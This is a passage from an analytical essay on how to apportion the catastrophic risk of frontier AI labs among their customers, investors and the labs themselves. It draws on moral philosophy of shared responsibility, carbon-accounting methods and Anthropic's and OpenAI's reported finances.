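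With better information, the difference a buyer expects its purchase to make may no longer match its average share. If the bank knows that the lab's sales are $35.28 billion, it knows they would be $35.27 billion without its purchase. The lab would order 35 clusters in either case, so the bank's marginal effect on that year's orders is zero. If a customer paying $300 million left, the lab's sales would fall below $35 billion, so that customer is responsible at the margin for a whole cluster, more than three times its proportional share.

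When risk responds smoothly to revenue, a short formula connects the two figures. For a buyer that supplies a small part of a lab's revenue:

expected change in risk = allocated risk × a × e

Here *a* is the fraction of the buyer's payment that the lab would lose if the buyer left, and *e* is the percentage by which risk rises when the lab's revenue rises by 1%. The expected change equals the allocated risk when *a* × *e* = 1. In the simplest case, the lab would lose the whole payment (*a* = 1) and risk is proportional to revenue (*e* = 1).

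The spending share overstates the buyer's effect by a factor of two if risk grows with the square root of revenue (*e* = 0.5), and understates it by the same factor if risk grows with the square of revenue (*e* = 2). If the lab could replace half of the bank's payment and *e* were 0.2, the bank's expected deaths would fall from 22,700 to 2,270. Nobody has measured *e* or the replaceable share of a payment for a frontier lab, so both values are only examples.

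### When they separate

Plentiful capital makes *e* small, whereas a lab that must earn the money before training its next model depends on every customer. Anthropic's reserves in June were about 13,000 times what the bank pays in a year, so losing the bank would be very unlikely to change its plans for the next model. Investors might react, though, if many customers left at once.

Limited computing capacity makes *a* small because customers compete for the same machines, so when one leaves, another can use the spare capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic put its subscribers' use of outside agent tools on a separate meter, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). One reason for such limits is that a subscriber who uses an AI service ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and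 how will it affect chatbots?* explains.

OpenAI introduced its first subscriptions in response to this kind of shortage. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public (2026) that they were meant to keep the site usable when demand was too high, and that the revenue was "a really nice side effect". An early subscriber's $20 mostly bought better access to scarce computing, but the formula would have treated it like any other payment.

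The heaviest users of flat-fee plans can cost a lab far more than they pay. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every OpenAI and Anthropic subscription and calculated the most a user could get from each. A $200 ChatGPT plan could provide as much as $14,000 of use at the prices OpenAI charges developers. OpenAI's own cost is lower. If serving costs 15 cents per dollar of list price, close to Anthropic's average across its business, the user costs OpenAI $2,100 and pays $200. Such a user may slow the lab down slightly despite having a positive spending share.

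A shortage has this effect only while the lab keeps its prices fixed and makes customers wait. If the lab instead raised prices to match demand, the bank's demand would push up the price for everybody, and the lab would earn more without answering more queries. Over several years, the lab can also expand. A long waiting list is a good reason to order more computing, so a purchase that changes nothing this quarter may affect what the lab builds in 2028.

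Replacement can also happen between labs. Axios reports that when Anthropic tightened its limits, OpenAI tried to attract annoyed users. If the bank moves its $10 million from Anthropic to OpenAI, the industry's total revenue stays the same. If OpenAI is the more dangerous lab to fund, the move raises the risk.

A buyer may be right that someone else would have bought in its place, but this cannot be true of all customers together. Suppose the waiting list can replace 5% of the lab's revenue. If one bank leaves alone, revenue does not change. If customers who supply half of the revenue leave together, the lab recovers 5% and loses 45%, or nine-tenths of their combined share. Spending share is therefore a better guide to the difference purchases make for a large group of buyers acting together than for any one of them.

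### Two offsets for a subscription

In October 2025, Michael Dickens, who subscribes to Claude and donates to AI safety work, tried to calculate how much a subscriber should give to safety charities to offset the harm of paying an AI lab. His calculation has five steps.

1. A subscriber pays a lab $1.
2. The lab's valuation rises by about $7. Dickens took this multiple from typical start-ups. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue, but Dickens put most of the difference down to hopes for future products.
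3. The lab raises and spends between 5% and 20% of the added value. At 10%, that is 70 cents.
4. The 70 cents is divided by the total that frontier labs will spend in 2026, which Dickens put at $66 billion.
5. The result is multiplied by the cost of offsetting all the harm that the labs do. Dickens guessed that AI safety work receives $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. That makes $300 million to $10 billion.

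With $5 billion in the last step, the whole calculation is:

$1 × 7 × 10% ÷ $66 billion × $5 billion = $0.053

Dickens used ranges for the uncertain inputs, which gave a spread of answers with a median of $0.06 and a mean of $0.87 per dollar spent. For a $20 subscription, the median is $1.20 a month and the mean is about $17. For the bank, they are $600,000 and $8.7 million a year.

The mean ($0.87) is over 14 times the median ($0.06) because it includes a small chance that the harm is very large. Someone who wants to cover the expected harm should use the mean, but it depends heavily on extreme inputs. Even a valuation multiple of 36, a spending rate of 20% and a cost of $10 billion give an answer of only $1.09, and some answers must be higher still to produce this mean with this median.

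The $66 billion is also doubtful. Dickens counted $63 billion that three labs had raised, and assumed that they accounted for half of the industry's spending and would spend the money over 18 months. Those assumptions give $84 billion a year, which would lower the donation by about a fifth. Both figures are now out of date, since Anthropic alone took in $110.8 billion from financing in the first half of 2026. Higher industry spending makes each dollar's share smaller, but the cost of offsetting the labs' harm has probably risen too.

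The first three steps estimate a marginal effect, which is how much more a lab would spend if it received one more dollar of revenue. The last two use a proportional share. They assign 70 cents a share of the harm equal to its share of the industry's spending, which is average attribution with spending as the allocation key. Brander warns against this kind of mixture. It causes no error if risk is proportional to spending, but if the labs' first $60 billion is enough to create most of the danger, another 70 cents adds much less than the model implies.

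The last step also averages the benefit of donations. If the best safety projects are short of money, the next dollar given to them does more good than the average dollar would in a program of $5 billion, so the subscriber owes less. Dickens acknowledges that a donation might do more or less good than the average.

The first half is also less marginal than it looks, because the multiple of seven is an average, the value of a typical start-up divided by its revenue. It doesn't show how much a valuation rises with one more dollar of revenue. Dickens looked briefly for evidence on how funding grows with revenue and found nothing useful. The model also leaves out what the lab can do with the dollar. Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar after serving its customers, so counting that money could more than double the 70 cents.

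Dickens decided to give $240 a year, a dollar for every dollar spent on Claude, because the model was imprecise and one-to-one is a round number. Ladish's 2023 offset used the same ratio, without a model. When asked why, Ladish said there was no principled reason for it, but one-to-one was an obvious figure for people to settle on. Ladish also doubted that estimates of the harm would help much in setting offsets.

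Ladish's reasons depend on how other people respond. A common objection to offsets is that people should give money wherever it does the most good, whatever harm they have contributed to. Ladish thought this was a decent point, but answered that a public donation is a costly sign of concern that can help people coordinate. If it leads others to join in, its effect could be much larger than the harm from one subscription, just as Ana made a large difference when three other rescuers needed her. If nobody notices, the donation does only as much good as the money itself. That could be less than it seems, because half of Ladish's $480 was to go to MIRI, whose staff had said it was not badly short of funds.

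## Whether moral responsibility comes in shares that add up to a whole

Suppose the bank's $10 million contract, its use of the models and its managers' knowledge of the lab all stayed the same, while growth in other customers' spending cut its share of Anthropic's revenue from 0.22% to 0.028%. If spending share measures moral responsibility, the bank became about an eighth as responsible for the lab's risk without doing anything differently.

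The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that it is a mistake to talk as if every outcome came with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that each extra responsible person leaves less for the others. Alex Kaiserman, another philosopher, calls this the *pie fallacy*. The idea may sound natural because people often feel that their part in something is smaller when more people take part. But Kaiserman and Zimmerman both hold that a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them. A formula that divides by everyone's payments conflicts with this view, unless other buyers' payments also change the connection between the bank's own money and the risk.

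### Three shootings

Kaiserman divides the connection between a person and an outcome into three dimensions. The causal dimension is how much the person's action contributed to the outcome. The agential dimension is how freely the person acted, by which Kaiserman means how far the person was responding to reasons. A kleptomaniac who compulsively steals a watch causes the owner's loss but isn't responsible for it. The epistemic dimension is whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. Someone who walks a dog in the park on a bright day isn't responsible if lightning strikes the dog.

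Three cases isolate the causal dimension, because the gunmen in them all act freely and expect to kill:

- One Assassin: a gunman shoots a man, who dies.
- Two Assassins: as in Parfit's case of the two shooters, either gunman's bullet would have killed the man.
- Hardy Victim: two gunmen shoot the man at the same moment, but he is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Neither gunman knows this.

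Zimmerman and Kaiserman agree that each gunman in Two Assassins is as responsible as one who acts alone. If responsibility for a death were a fixed amount divided among the killers, a murderer could halve his own by recruiting an accomplice.

Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about Hardy Victim. Zimmerman thinks each gunman is still fully responsible, because any shot kills only if other conditions hold, such as there being no wall in front of the victim, and the other bullet is just another such condition. Kaiserman answers that when we assign responsibility, we treat some facts as background and others as causes. He counts the missing wall as background but the other bullet as a cause, and concludes that each gunman did only part of the killing.

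This answer relies on an account in which the causes of an effect are a set of events that were enough to produce it together, but would not have been enough if any one of them were missing. In Two Assassins, each bullet is such a set by itself, so the death has two complete causes. In Hardy Victim, only the two bullets together are enough. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, concludes that causation does not come in degrees, but that several causes can contribute to one effect to different extents.

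Shares of responsibility need not add up to a whole, even when every contribution is partial. In Hardy Victim, one gunman's contribution is smaller if the other's is larger. But if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf, the first gunman's contribution would be the same, and nobody would be responsible for the rest. If customers' money supplied half of what made a lab's next model dangerous and a lucky discovery supplied the other half, a formula that divides the whole risk among the customers would assign them twice what they contributed.

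### Which gunman contributes more

Allocating responsibility by spending share depends on the principle that a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution, which Bernstein calls Proportionality in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*. Bernstein finds the principle plausible, but it gives no clear answer about whether each gunman is more responsible in Two Assassins or in Hardy Victim. If causing an outcome means producing it, the way one falling domino topples the next, each gunman contributes more in Two Assassins, where either bullet alone is enough to kill. If it means making a difference to the outcome, each contributes more in Hardy Victim, where either could have saved the victim by not shooting. Bernstein sees no principled rule for choosing between these two ideas of causation.

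The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed scoring a person's responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what the person did. In Two Assassins, the death would depend on either gunman if the other held his fire, so N is 1 and each scores a half. In Hardy Victim, the death already depends on both gunmen, so N is 0 and each scores one.

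| How responsible is each gunman? | One Assassin | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed pie, cut equally | fully | half | half |
| Zimmerman | fully | fully | fully |
| Kaiserman | fully | fully | partly |
| Chockler and Halpern | fully | half | fully |

Many people think that each person is less responsible for a harm when more people cause it. Bernstein notes that many have this intuition about a hundred assassins who each press a button that is enough to kill the victim. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, describe an experiment in which people judged businesses that had dumped waste. The more businesses had caused the contamination, the weaker a cause people thought each one was, and they were no less confident in their answers. An intuition this common deserves some weight, but in the case of the assassins it implies that a person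 who willingly did enough to kill somebody is responsible for 1% of a murder, which is hard to believe.

Another of Bernstein's cases, like the buyers' case, involves unequal sums of money. Joe needs $800 for his rent. Two friends owe him $500 each and two owe him $300 each, but none of them pays and Joe loses his home. The friends who owed $500 seem more responsible, as a bigger buyer would under the spending formula. But no single friend's payment would have saved Joe's home, because even $500 would not have covered the rent. If one friend from each pair had paid, Joe would have kept his home, so the other two would not have been responsible for his losing it.

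Bernstein calls this dependence on other people's conduct *proportionality luck*. Anyone who measures moral responsibility by spending share has to accept a lot of this luck, because the bank's share depends on purchases it can neither see nor influence.

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, rejects Proportionality. In one case, two people who have planned a murder find their victim at the edge of a cliff, and each gives a slight push. One push happens to be twice as strong as the other, but the two people seem equally to blame. Demirtas concludes that how much blame people deserve depends only on internal matters such as control and awareness, not on what they cause. On this view, a bank that paid the lab $10 million and a bank whose $10 million transfer to the lab failed would be equally to blame.

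### Responsibility as a shift in probability

Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, gives an account that is friendlier to shares. People who choose autonomously and know the odds are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their choice raised its probability:

degree of responsibility = chance of the outcome given the choice − chance of the outcome just before the choice

Measuring responsibility by how much a choice raises the chance of harm suits buyers of AI, who so far can be responsible only for a higher chance of catastrophe. Each buyer's responsibility is expressed in percentage points and can be very small. But the points don't add up to a fixed total. Suppose each of two gunmen has a 1% chance of shooting, so that just before they choose, the victim has a 1.99% chance of being shot. If both choose to fire at the same moment, each raises that chance to 100%,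 so each is responsible for about 98 points. Vallentyne says that these figures should not be added, and that each gunman is almost fully responsible for the death. If one gunman chooses first and makes the death certain, the other is not responsible for it at all, though he is still responsible for intending to kill.

The baseline in this account includes how likely the person already was to make the choice. Suppose that renewing the bank's contract, compared with leaving, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 2.8 in a million, which is the bank's share by spending if the total risk is 1%. If the managers were already 90% likely to renew, the baseline includes most of that increase, and their decision adds only 0.28 in a million. If they were 10% likely to renew, it adds 2.52 in a million. Two banks that spent the same amount and had the same effect on the lab could therefore have figures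 that differ by a factor of nine, with the smaller figure going to the bank that was more likely to renew.

Vallentyne accepts results like this for a single choice, but adds that people's past choices, including those that shaped their habits, also contribute to their responsibility. A bank that has renewed every year could therefore be responsible for much more than its latest renewal suggests. Working this out would require a history of the bank's decisions as well as its invoices.

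### Money that passes through a lab's decisions

The bank's money adds to the risk only if the lab decides to spend it on more powerful models. Courts have long held that a free decision partway along a chain of events can reduce the responsibility of whoever started it. Kaiserman gives the example of a man who plants a bomb outside his enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it, and the victim dies. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his own flame had reached the bomb.

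But the bomber would seem less responsible in the same way if lightning, rather than the passer-by, had relit the fuse, so the passer-by can't have taken over part of the bomber's responsibility. The bomber seems less responsible because lighting the fuse was no longer enough, under normal circumstances, to kill the victim. By contrast, if a passenger jumps from an out-of-control car in fear for his life and breaks a leg, the reckless driver is still fully responsible, because jumping was reasonable.

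The bank's part in the added risk depends largely on whether it is normal for a lab to spend its revenue on a stronger model. It is normal in the sense of common, since frontier labs do this all the time and Anthropic tells customers in its filing to expect it. In that sense, the lab's decision would be part of the background, and its customers' payments might together be a complete cause of the added risk. But "normal" can also mean proper, and someone who thinks racing is reckless would count the lab's decision as a separate cause alongside the payments. Oddly, the worse someone thinks of the lab's decision, the smaller the part they would assign to its customers.

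The lab might also say that customers and rivals left it no choice. In another of Kaiserman's cases, a villain sends a runaway trolley toward ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it to a track where it will kill one person, the villain's real target. Some philosophers think all the responsibility shifts from the bystander to the villain. Kaiserman replies that the bystander is just as responsible for the death as if the trolley had run away by accident, though the bystander may deserve praise for saving ten lives. The bystander would not be responsible if the villain had used hypnosis to control the bystander's every movement.

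Unlike a person under hypnosis, a lab that races because its customers want better models is still responding to reasons, so it remains responsible for what it builds. But its customers aren't excused just because the lab made the final decision. Both might be fully responsible for the same risk, which is impossible if shares of responsibility have to add up to 100%.

### When nobody seems responsible

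Someone might object that large groups will escape responsibility if it doesn't divide. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and sank, killing nearly two hundred people. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but the judge threw the cases out. Communication in the company was so poor that nobody could prove the defendants knew about earlier sailings with open doors.

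Kaiserman rejects the idea of filling the gap by holding the company responsible and giving each member a portion. If a terrorist kills someone on his own initiative, it makes no difference to his responsibility whether his organization has secretly cancelled his membership. The better approach is to trace responsibility back to earlier choices. A doctor who skips mandatory training on a dangerous drug is responsible for later harming patients with it, even though the doctor doesn't know the danger by then. Managers who let a company's communications deteriorate may be responsible in the same way.

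Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome for which nobody is responsible a *responsibility void*. On their account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they can act intentionally, contributed causally to it, and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. Suppose two friends forget to agree on which of two equally likely spots to meet at, and they go to different ones. Neither could have reduced the chance that they would miss each other, so neither is responsible. A void can also arise when everyone has a justified but false belief. If every customer of a lab had good reason to think there was no chance that its money mattered, none of them would be responsible, even if together they had paid for the race.

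Braham and van Hees prove that no system of collective decisions can guarantee all three of the following:

- No dictator: no single participant can force any outcome it likes.
- No voids: somebody is responsible for every feature of the outcome.
- Uniformity: everyone who is responsible for some feature of the outcome is responsible for exactly the same features.

Dividing responsibility by spending assumes that the buyers' shares cover the whole risk and that all buyers are responsible for the same thing. These assumptions can fail because no single buyer determines the outcome. For example, one customer's money might make the leading lab's model more powerful, while another's keeps a struggling rival in the race. The two customers would then be responsible for different things, and their shares would not be parts of one total.

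The theorem shows only that such cases are possible, and it treats people as either responsible or not, without degrees. Braham and van Hees point out that uniformity spares people from arguing about how much more responsible one person is than another, which is also much of the appeal of a spending share. But they would still rather give up uniformity than allow voids.

### Buyers who pay the same

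In each of three pairs of customers, both customers pay the same lab $10 million a year, but there is a good case for treating them differently.

Suppose the managers of one bank know that the lab's models might soon improve faster than its safety measures, and the managers of another bank don't. Kaiserman, Vallentyne and Demirtas all make responsibility depend on what a person knew or should have known, so ignorance might excuse the second bank's managers. But Anthropic has described these dangers in a public filing, and a bank that spends $10 million a year could reasonably ask someone to read it. If its managers never looked, they are like the doctor who skipped the training. A firm that bought accounting software with no sign that it contained a frontier model has a much better excuse.

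**Pressure on the lab.** One customer says it will leave unless the next model arrives by spring. Another says it will leave unless outside experts test the next model before release. The customers differ causally, because their demands may change what the lab does. These demands might matter far more than the money, but an invoice doesn't record them. The customers also differ in what they care about. Demirtas thinks a shopkeeper who is honest because honesty is right deserves more praise than one who is honest because it is good for business. By the same reasoning, a bank that asks for testing only to protect its reputation deserves less credit than one that wants to prevent a catastrophe, even if their letters to the lab are identical.

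A software company could do the same work with a less advanced model for slightly more money. A hospital can't, because its only approved records system runs on the lab's model and replacing the system would endanger patients for months. Braham and van Hees would say that the hospital isn't responsible, because it has no reasonable alternative. Their example is a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by seriously risking his life. On Vallentyne's account, the hospital would be less responsible than the software company but still partly responsible, because pressure makes a choice more predictable and so the choice itself shifts the odds less. For Kaiserman, the hospital may be just as responsible as the software company, because it too acts for reasons, but its duty to its patients could mean that it deserves no blame.

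These accounts disagree about whether the hospital is responsible, but they all give grounds for blaming it less than the software company.

### Whether money measures the causal part

A defender of the spending share can accept all of this and reply that the share measures only causal contribution, so anyone assigning blame should then adjust for knowledge, freedom and motive. A good measure of causal contribution would also have other uses, since Kaiserman thinks courts should set damages by it. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if spending tracks causal contribution.

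There is a good argument that moral responsibility comes in shares that add up to a whole. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, survey at least seven ways to measure how much an event contributes to an outcome. One is to count the combinations of events that would be enough to produce the outcome, but would not be enough without that event. Suppose one factory tips two litres of poison into a river, another tips in half a litre, and one litre is enough to kill the fish. We can treat each half-litre as a separate event. Any two of the five would have been enough, so each makes a fifth of the contribution. The first factory is therefore responsible for four-fifths, which is also its share of the poison. If we treat each dollar as a separate event in the same way, every buyer's causal contribution equals its share of the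 spending, whatever minimum revenue the lab needs.

However, the bank's managers did not make ten million separate decisions to pay a dollar. Counting each customer's payment as a single event gives different results. Suppose again that three customers pay 50, 30 and 20, and that the lab needs 60. The payment of 50 is necessary in three sufficient combinations: with the 30, with the 20, and with both. The other two payments are each necessary in only one. The contributions are 60%, 20% and 20%, compared with spending shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. We cannot tell from the facts about the lab or its customers which way of counting is correct.

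Baron and colleagues argue that no single measure of causal contribution is the right one. They imagine that one of them had the main idea for their paper, another put in most of the hours, and a third wrote most of the words. There may be no answer to who contributed most overall. A lab's customers could differ in the same way. One might bring in the most revenue, another might have persuaded investors to take the lab seriously, and a third might have found the faults that made its coding tool worth buying once they were fixed.

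For many purposes, Baron and colleagues think we can instead ask how much of something each person caused. A company that dumps more poison causes more pollution, and we can blame it more without deciding whether it is "more of a cause". In the same way, the bank causes more of the lab's revenue than the subscriber does. But if two people kill someone, neither causes more of the death, and a catastrophe is like a death in this respect. Even when a harm does come in amounts, the amount each person caused may be the wrong basis for blame. If one director's mild carelessness costs a company $1 million and another's gross negligence costs it $100,000, the second director may well be more to blame for its bankruptcy.

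Illari and colleagues think Baron and colleagues give up on degrees of causation too easily. People's judgments of degree are consistent across many experiments, and a measure can be useful without being the only one. For example, if winning a prize takes both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as the greater cause because it was less likely. Someone who judged the AI race this way might think money matters less than computing power, which is scarce, since the leading labs have plenty of money. But even Illari and colleagues agree that degrees of causation can't settle degrees of moral responsibility.

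The defender could still point out that a risk, unlike a death, has an amount, so one buyer can cause more of it than another. But the amount a buyer causes is its marginal effect, which a waiting list can reduce to zero without changing the buyer's share of spending.

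## Dividing responsibility among buyers, investors and the labs

The spending formula divides all of a lab's risk among its customers, leaving none for the people who build or finance the models. Even someone who thinks that shares of responsibility should add up to 100 percent must first decide how much belongs to customers as a group, then divide that part in proportion to spending. Environmental economists have debated a similar question for decades, mostly about which country should be held responsible for the emissions from producing traded goods.

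### Producers, consumers and earners

*Producer responsibility* assigns emissions to whoever releases them, as national emissions inventories generally do. *Consumer responsibility* assigns the same emissions to the final buyer of the product, wherever the factory is. The choice can matter a great deal for a small trading country. *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of Denmark, which imports hydroelectricity from its neighbours in wet years and sells them power from coal in dry ones. The official Danish inventory corrects for this trade so that the country's reported emissions don't rise and fall with Scandinavian rainfall.

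*Income-based responsibility* assigns emissions to those who earn money supplying what the emitter needs. An oil company would be responsible for the exhaust from its customers' cars, and a factory's workers and shareholders would be responsible for its smoke.

Producer responsibility assigns all of the risk from a frontier lab to the lab itself. Income-based responsibility divides it among the lab's employees, shareholders and chip suppliers. The spending formula is a form of consumer responsibility, and its proponents need to justify assigning no responsibility to anyone but buyers.

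Legal Planet's *Carbon Responsibility* argues for holding producers mainly responsible. Americans plainly have the main responsibility for water pollution from American farms, even if the crops are exported, and the same logic seems to apply to carbon from Chinese factories, since nobody forced China to make cheap goods or stopped it from controlling its emissions. The best counterargument, in Legal Planet's view, is that consumers benefited from the lower prices that careless production made possible.

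Both arguments also apply to AI. The bank cannot order a lab to test a model for another month, which is a good reason to leave most of the responsibility with the lab. But if the lab skips that testing and the bank gets a better model sooner, the bank has benefited from the risk. That seems a fair reason to assign the bank some of the responsibility, though it hardly justifies assigning all of it to customers.

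One compromise is to average the responsibility calculated from each end of the chain. Lenzen and colleagues discuss an indicator by Rodrigues and others that assigns a country half of the emissions behind what it consumes and half of the emissions that its labour and capital make possible. They reject the equal weighting because the parties to a trade are rarely equals, and some have far more information and choice than others. For example, a lab knows much more about its unreleased models than a customer such as the bank does.

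### Splitting the risk at every sale

Lenzen and colleagues' alternative builds on *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*, in which Gallego and Lenzen divide impacts among consumers, producers, workers and investors. Each supplier keeps part of the impact that reaches it and passes the rest to its customers, so every part is counted exactly once.

In the simplest version, each seller passes on half of its responsibility to its buyer. Suppose a lab starts with 100 units of risk and sells model access to a software reseller, which builds it into a product for a bank. The lab keeps 50 units, the reseller keeps 25 and the bank gets 25. If a second reseller buys the product from the first and sells it unchanged to the bank, the second reseller keeps 12.5 units and the bank's share falls to 12.5, although the software and the underlying model are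 the same. Firms could therefore reduce their figures by splitting themselves up on paper.

Lenzen and colleagues solve this by letting the fraction depend on how much each supplier contributes to the product's value:

fraction kept = value added ÷ net output

Value added is a supplier's sales minus what it bought from other firms. Net output is its sales minus those between branches of the same industry. A middleman who adds no value keeps no responsibility, so an extra one doesn't change anyone else's share.

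Suppose the lab buys $6 million of computing and sells access to the reseller for $10 million. The reseller has no other outside costs and charges the bank $12.5 million.

| | Sales | Bought from other firms | Fraction kept | Risk received | Risk kept | Risk passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $10 million | $6 million | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Reseller | $12.5 million | $10 million | 20% | 60 | 12 | 48 |
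| Bank | – | – | – | 48 | 48 | – |

The bank is at the end of the chain here, but it could apply the rule to its own sales. If value added made up 60% of its sales, it would keep about 29 of the 48 units and pass the other 19 to its customers.

A spending share comes in when a supplier has more than one customer. Under the rule of Lenzen and colleagues, the fraction passed on depends only on the supplier, so it is the same for every dollar of sales, and each customer receives a part in proportion to its purchases. The spending formula then needs one more term:

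buyer's allocated risk = total risk × fraction the lab passes on × buyer's share of revenue

The method uses value added as a rough indicator of control. A firm that adds a lot of value has usually transformed what it bought, while one that adds little is closer to an agent. This is plausible for glass and packaged food, the examples that Lenzen and colleagues use, but less so for a frontier lab. If the lab in the example cut its price from $10 million to $8 million, it would keep only 25 units and pass on 75. More than a third of its responsibility would move to its customers, even though it would have as much control over its models as before.

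### The rule with real accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If it bought only computing from other firms, it would keep 52% of its risk and pass on 48%. At the illustrative 1% risk, the bank's allocation would drop from 22,700 expected deaths to about 10,900.

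Two quarters earlier, in late 2025, Anthropic took in only 67 cents for every dollar it spent on infrastructure, Tully reports, so its value added was negative. Under the rule, it would keep minus 49% of the risk and pass 149% to its customers. OpenAI has the same problem. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that it paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue. The rule is meant for fractions between zero and one, and a lab's share can easily fall outside that range when it spends heavily on training.

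Treating model development as an investment, as national statisticians treat research, would fix this. The lab would then subtract only the cost of serving customers, which was about 15 cents per dollar of revenue for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. It would keep 85% of the risk and pass 15% on to its customers. That split seems closer to how much control the lab has, but an accounting choice has cut the customers' share from 48% to 15%.

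Cloud marketplaces raise a similar difficulty, because the choice between gross and net accounting can change who bears the risk even when the same companies exchange the same amounts of money. Suppose the bank pays $10 million through a marketplace that keeps $1.5 million, and the lab spends $4 million on computing. If the marketplace counts as a reseller, the lab keeps 53% of the risk, the marketplace bears 7% and the bank bears 40%. If the marketplace counts as an agent whose fee is one of the lab's costs, the lab keeps 45% and the bank bears 55%.

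### How investors get a share

Carbon accounting has a separate method for investors. Scope 3's Category 15 covers investments, and under the 2011 standard a shareholder counts a proportional share of the company's Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. Many banks and fund managers follow the more detailed rules of the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, an industry group:

financed emissions = company's emissions × amount invested ÷ company's value

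The last fraction is the *attribution factor*. For a listed company, "value" means the market value of its shares plus its debt.

The share sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Leaving debt aside, a pension fund that bought $10 million of shares at that price owns 0.00067% of the company. At a 1% risk, the fund is responsible for about 530 expected deaths, compared with 22,700 for the bank that spent $10 million on Claude. A dollar of purchases counts for about 43 times as much as a dollar of shares only because the company's value is 43 times its yearly revenue. The fund is assigned a new share of responsibility each year it holds the stock, but at these values it would take 43 years to match one year of the bank's purchases.

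The attribution factor also does not account for where the money went. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders who sold received the other $1.9 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A fund that happened to get those shareholders' shares gave the lab no money, nor did anyone who has since bought shares on the stock exchange. Their demand may support the share price and help the lab raise money later, but that is a much weaker connection than giving it money directly.

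Owning shares doesn't always bring influence, either. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of Class N shares in a private sale. Anthropic describes these shares as having no votes except where the law requires them. The investment is about 1.7% of the lab's value, which corresponds to 1.4 million expected deaths. The founders' controlling share has no economic rights, so the attribution factor assigns no responsibility for holding it.

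A lender's share of responsibility is less stable than a shareholder's. When Anthropic's market value fell from $1.76 trillion to about $1 trillion in November, a fund's fraction of the stock did not change, but the attribution factor for a bank with a fixed $10 million loan would have risen by about three-quarters. The industry rules use the value at the end of the financial year, so the lender's share would depend heavily on the date the year ended.

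### Past 100 percent

The customers' shares add up to 100% of the lab's risk, and the investors' attribution factors add up to another 100%. At a 1% risk, or 80 million expected deaths, the customers as a group, the investors as a group and the lab are each responsible for all 80 million. Adding these figures would count the same expected deaths three times, for a total of 240 million.

The overlap may grow under proposed revisions to Scope 3. In GHG Protocol's March update, Revision C6 would have investors include the Scope 3 emissions of the companies they invest in, and Revision C10 would add debt to the calculation of a shareholder's proportion. If AI accounts followed C6, a bank that lent to the software reseller would take on part of the risk the reseller had received from the lab. If the bank also used the reseller's product, it would count some of that risk twice in its own accounts.

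Such overlaps are acceptable in an inventory but not in a formula that splits a single total. The formula could avoid them by first dividing the risk between customers and investors, then applying spending shares to the customers' part and attribution factors to the investors' part. The most natural way to size the two parts is by how much of the lab's work each group paid for.

### Who pays for the next model

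OpenAI earned $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives the same totals. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, so customers could not have paid for all of it even if serving them had cost nothing.

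How much of it they did pay for depends on which bills their money is supposed to have covered.

| Assumption about OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Part of R&D that customers paid for |
|---|---|
| It went to R&D before anything else | 68% |
| It covered every kind of cost in the same proportion | 38% |
| It paid for serving customers, then R&D | 29% |
| It paid for serving customers, marketing and administration, then R&D | 0% |

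Money is fungible, so the accounts can't be used to determine which row is right. There is some case for subtracting the cost of serving customers, as the third row does, because OpenAI would not have had those customers without serving them. The same reasoning applies to marketing, since OpenAI would not have had all of them without it, and subtracting that cost too brings the customers' share to zero.

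Anthropic's customers paid for much more of its costs. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion, according to Sacra. Revenue therefore covered about 96% of its costs. Those costs include $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations, which Rijo notes used no cash. In the first half of the year, the business brought in $3.93 billion more cash than it used, and Tully puts the surplus at about $3.45 billion after capital spending. On these figures, customers were paying for the whole operation, including training new models.

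The investors' share looks larger over Anthropic's lifetime. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had spent about $10 billion of its investors' money by June, while customers had paid it about $21 billion. Customers had therefore funded roughly two-thirds of its spending to that point, and investors the rest.

If responsibility for a lab's risk is divided according to who funds it, OpenAI's customers would share about 38% of its risk for 2025, and Anthropic's customers would share nearly all of its risk for 2026. An awkward consequence is that responsibility shifts from investors to customers when a lab begins to cover its own costs, even if it trains the same models in the same way. OpenAI's figures also date from when its business was much smaller than it is today.

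### Buyers who have not bought anything yet

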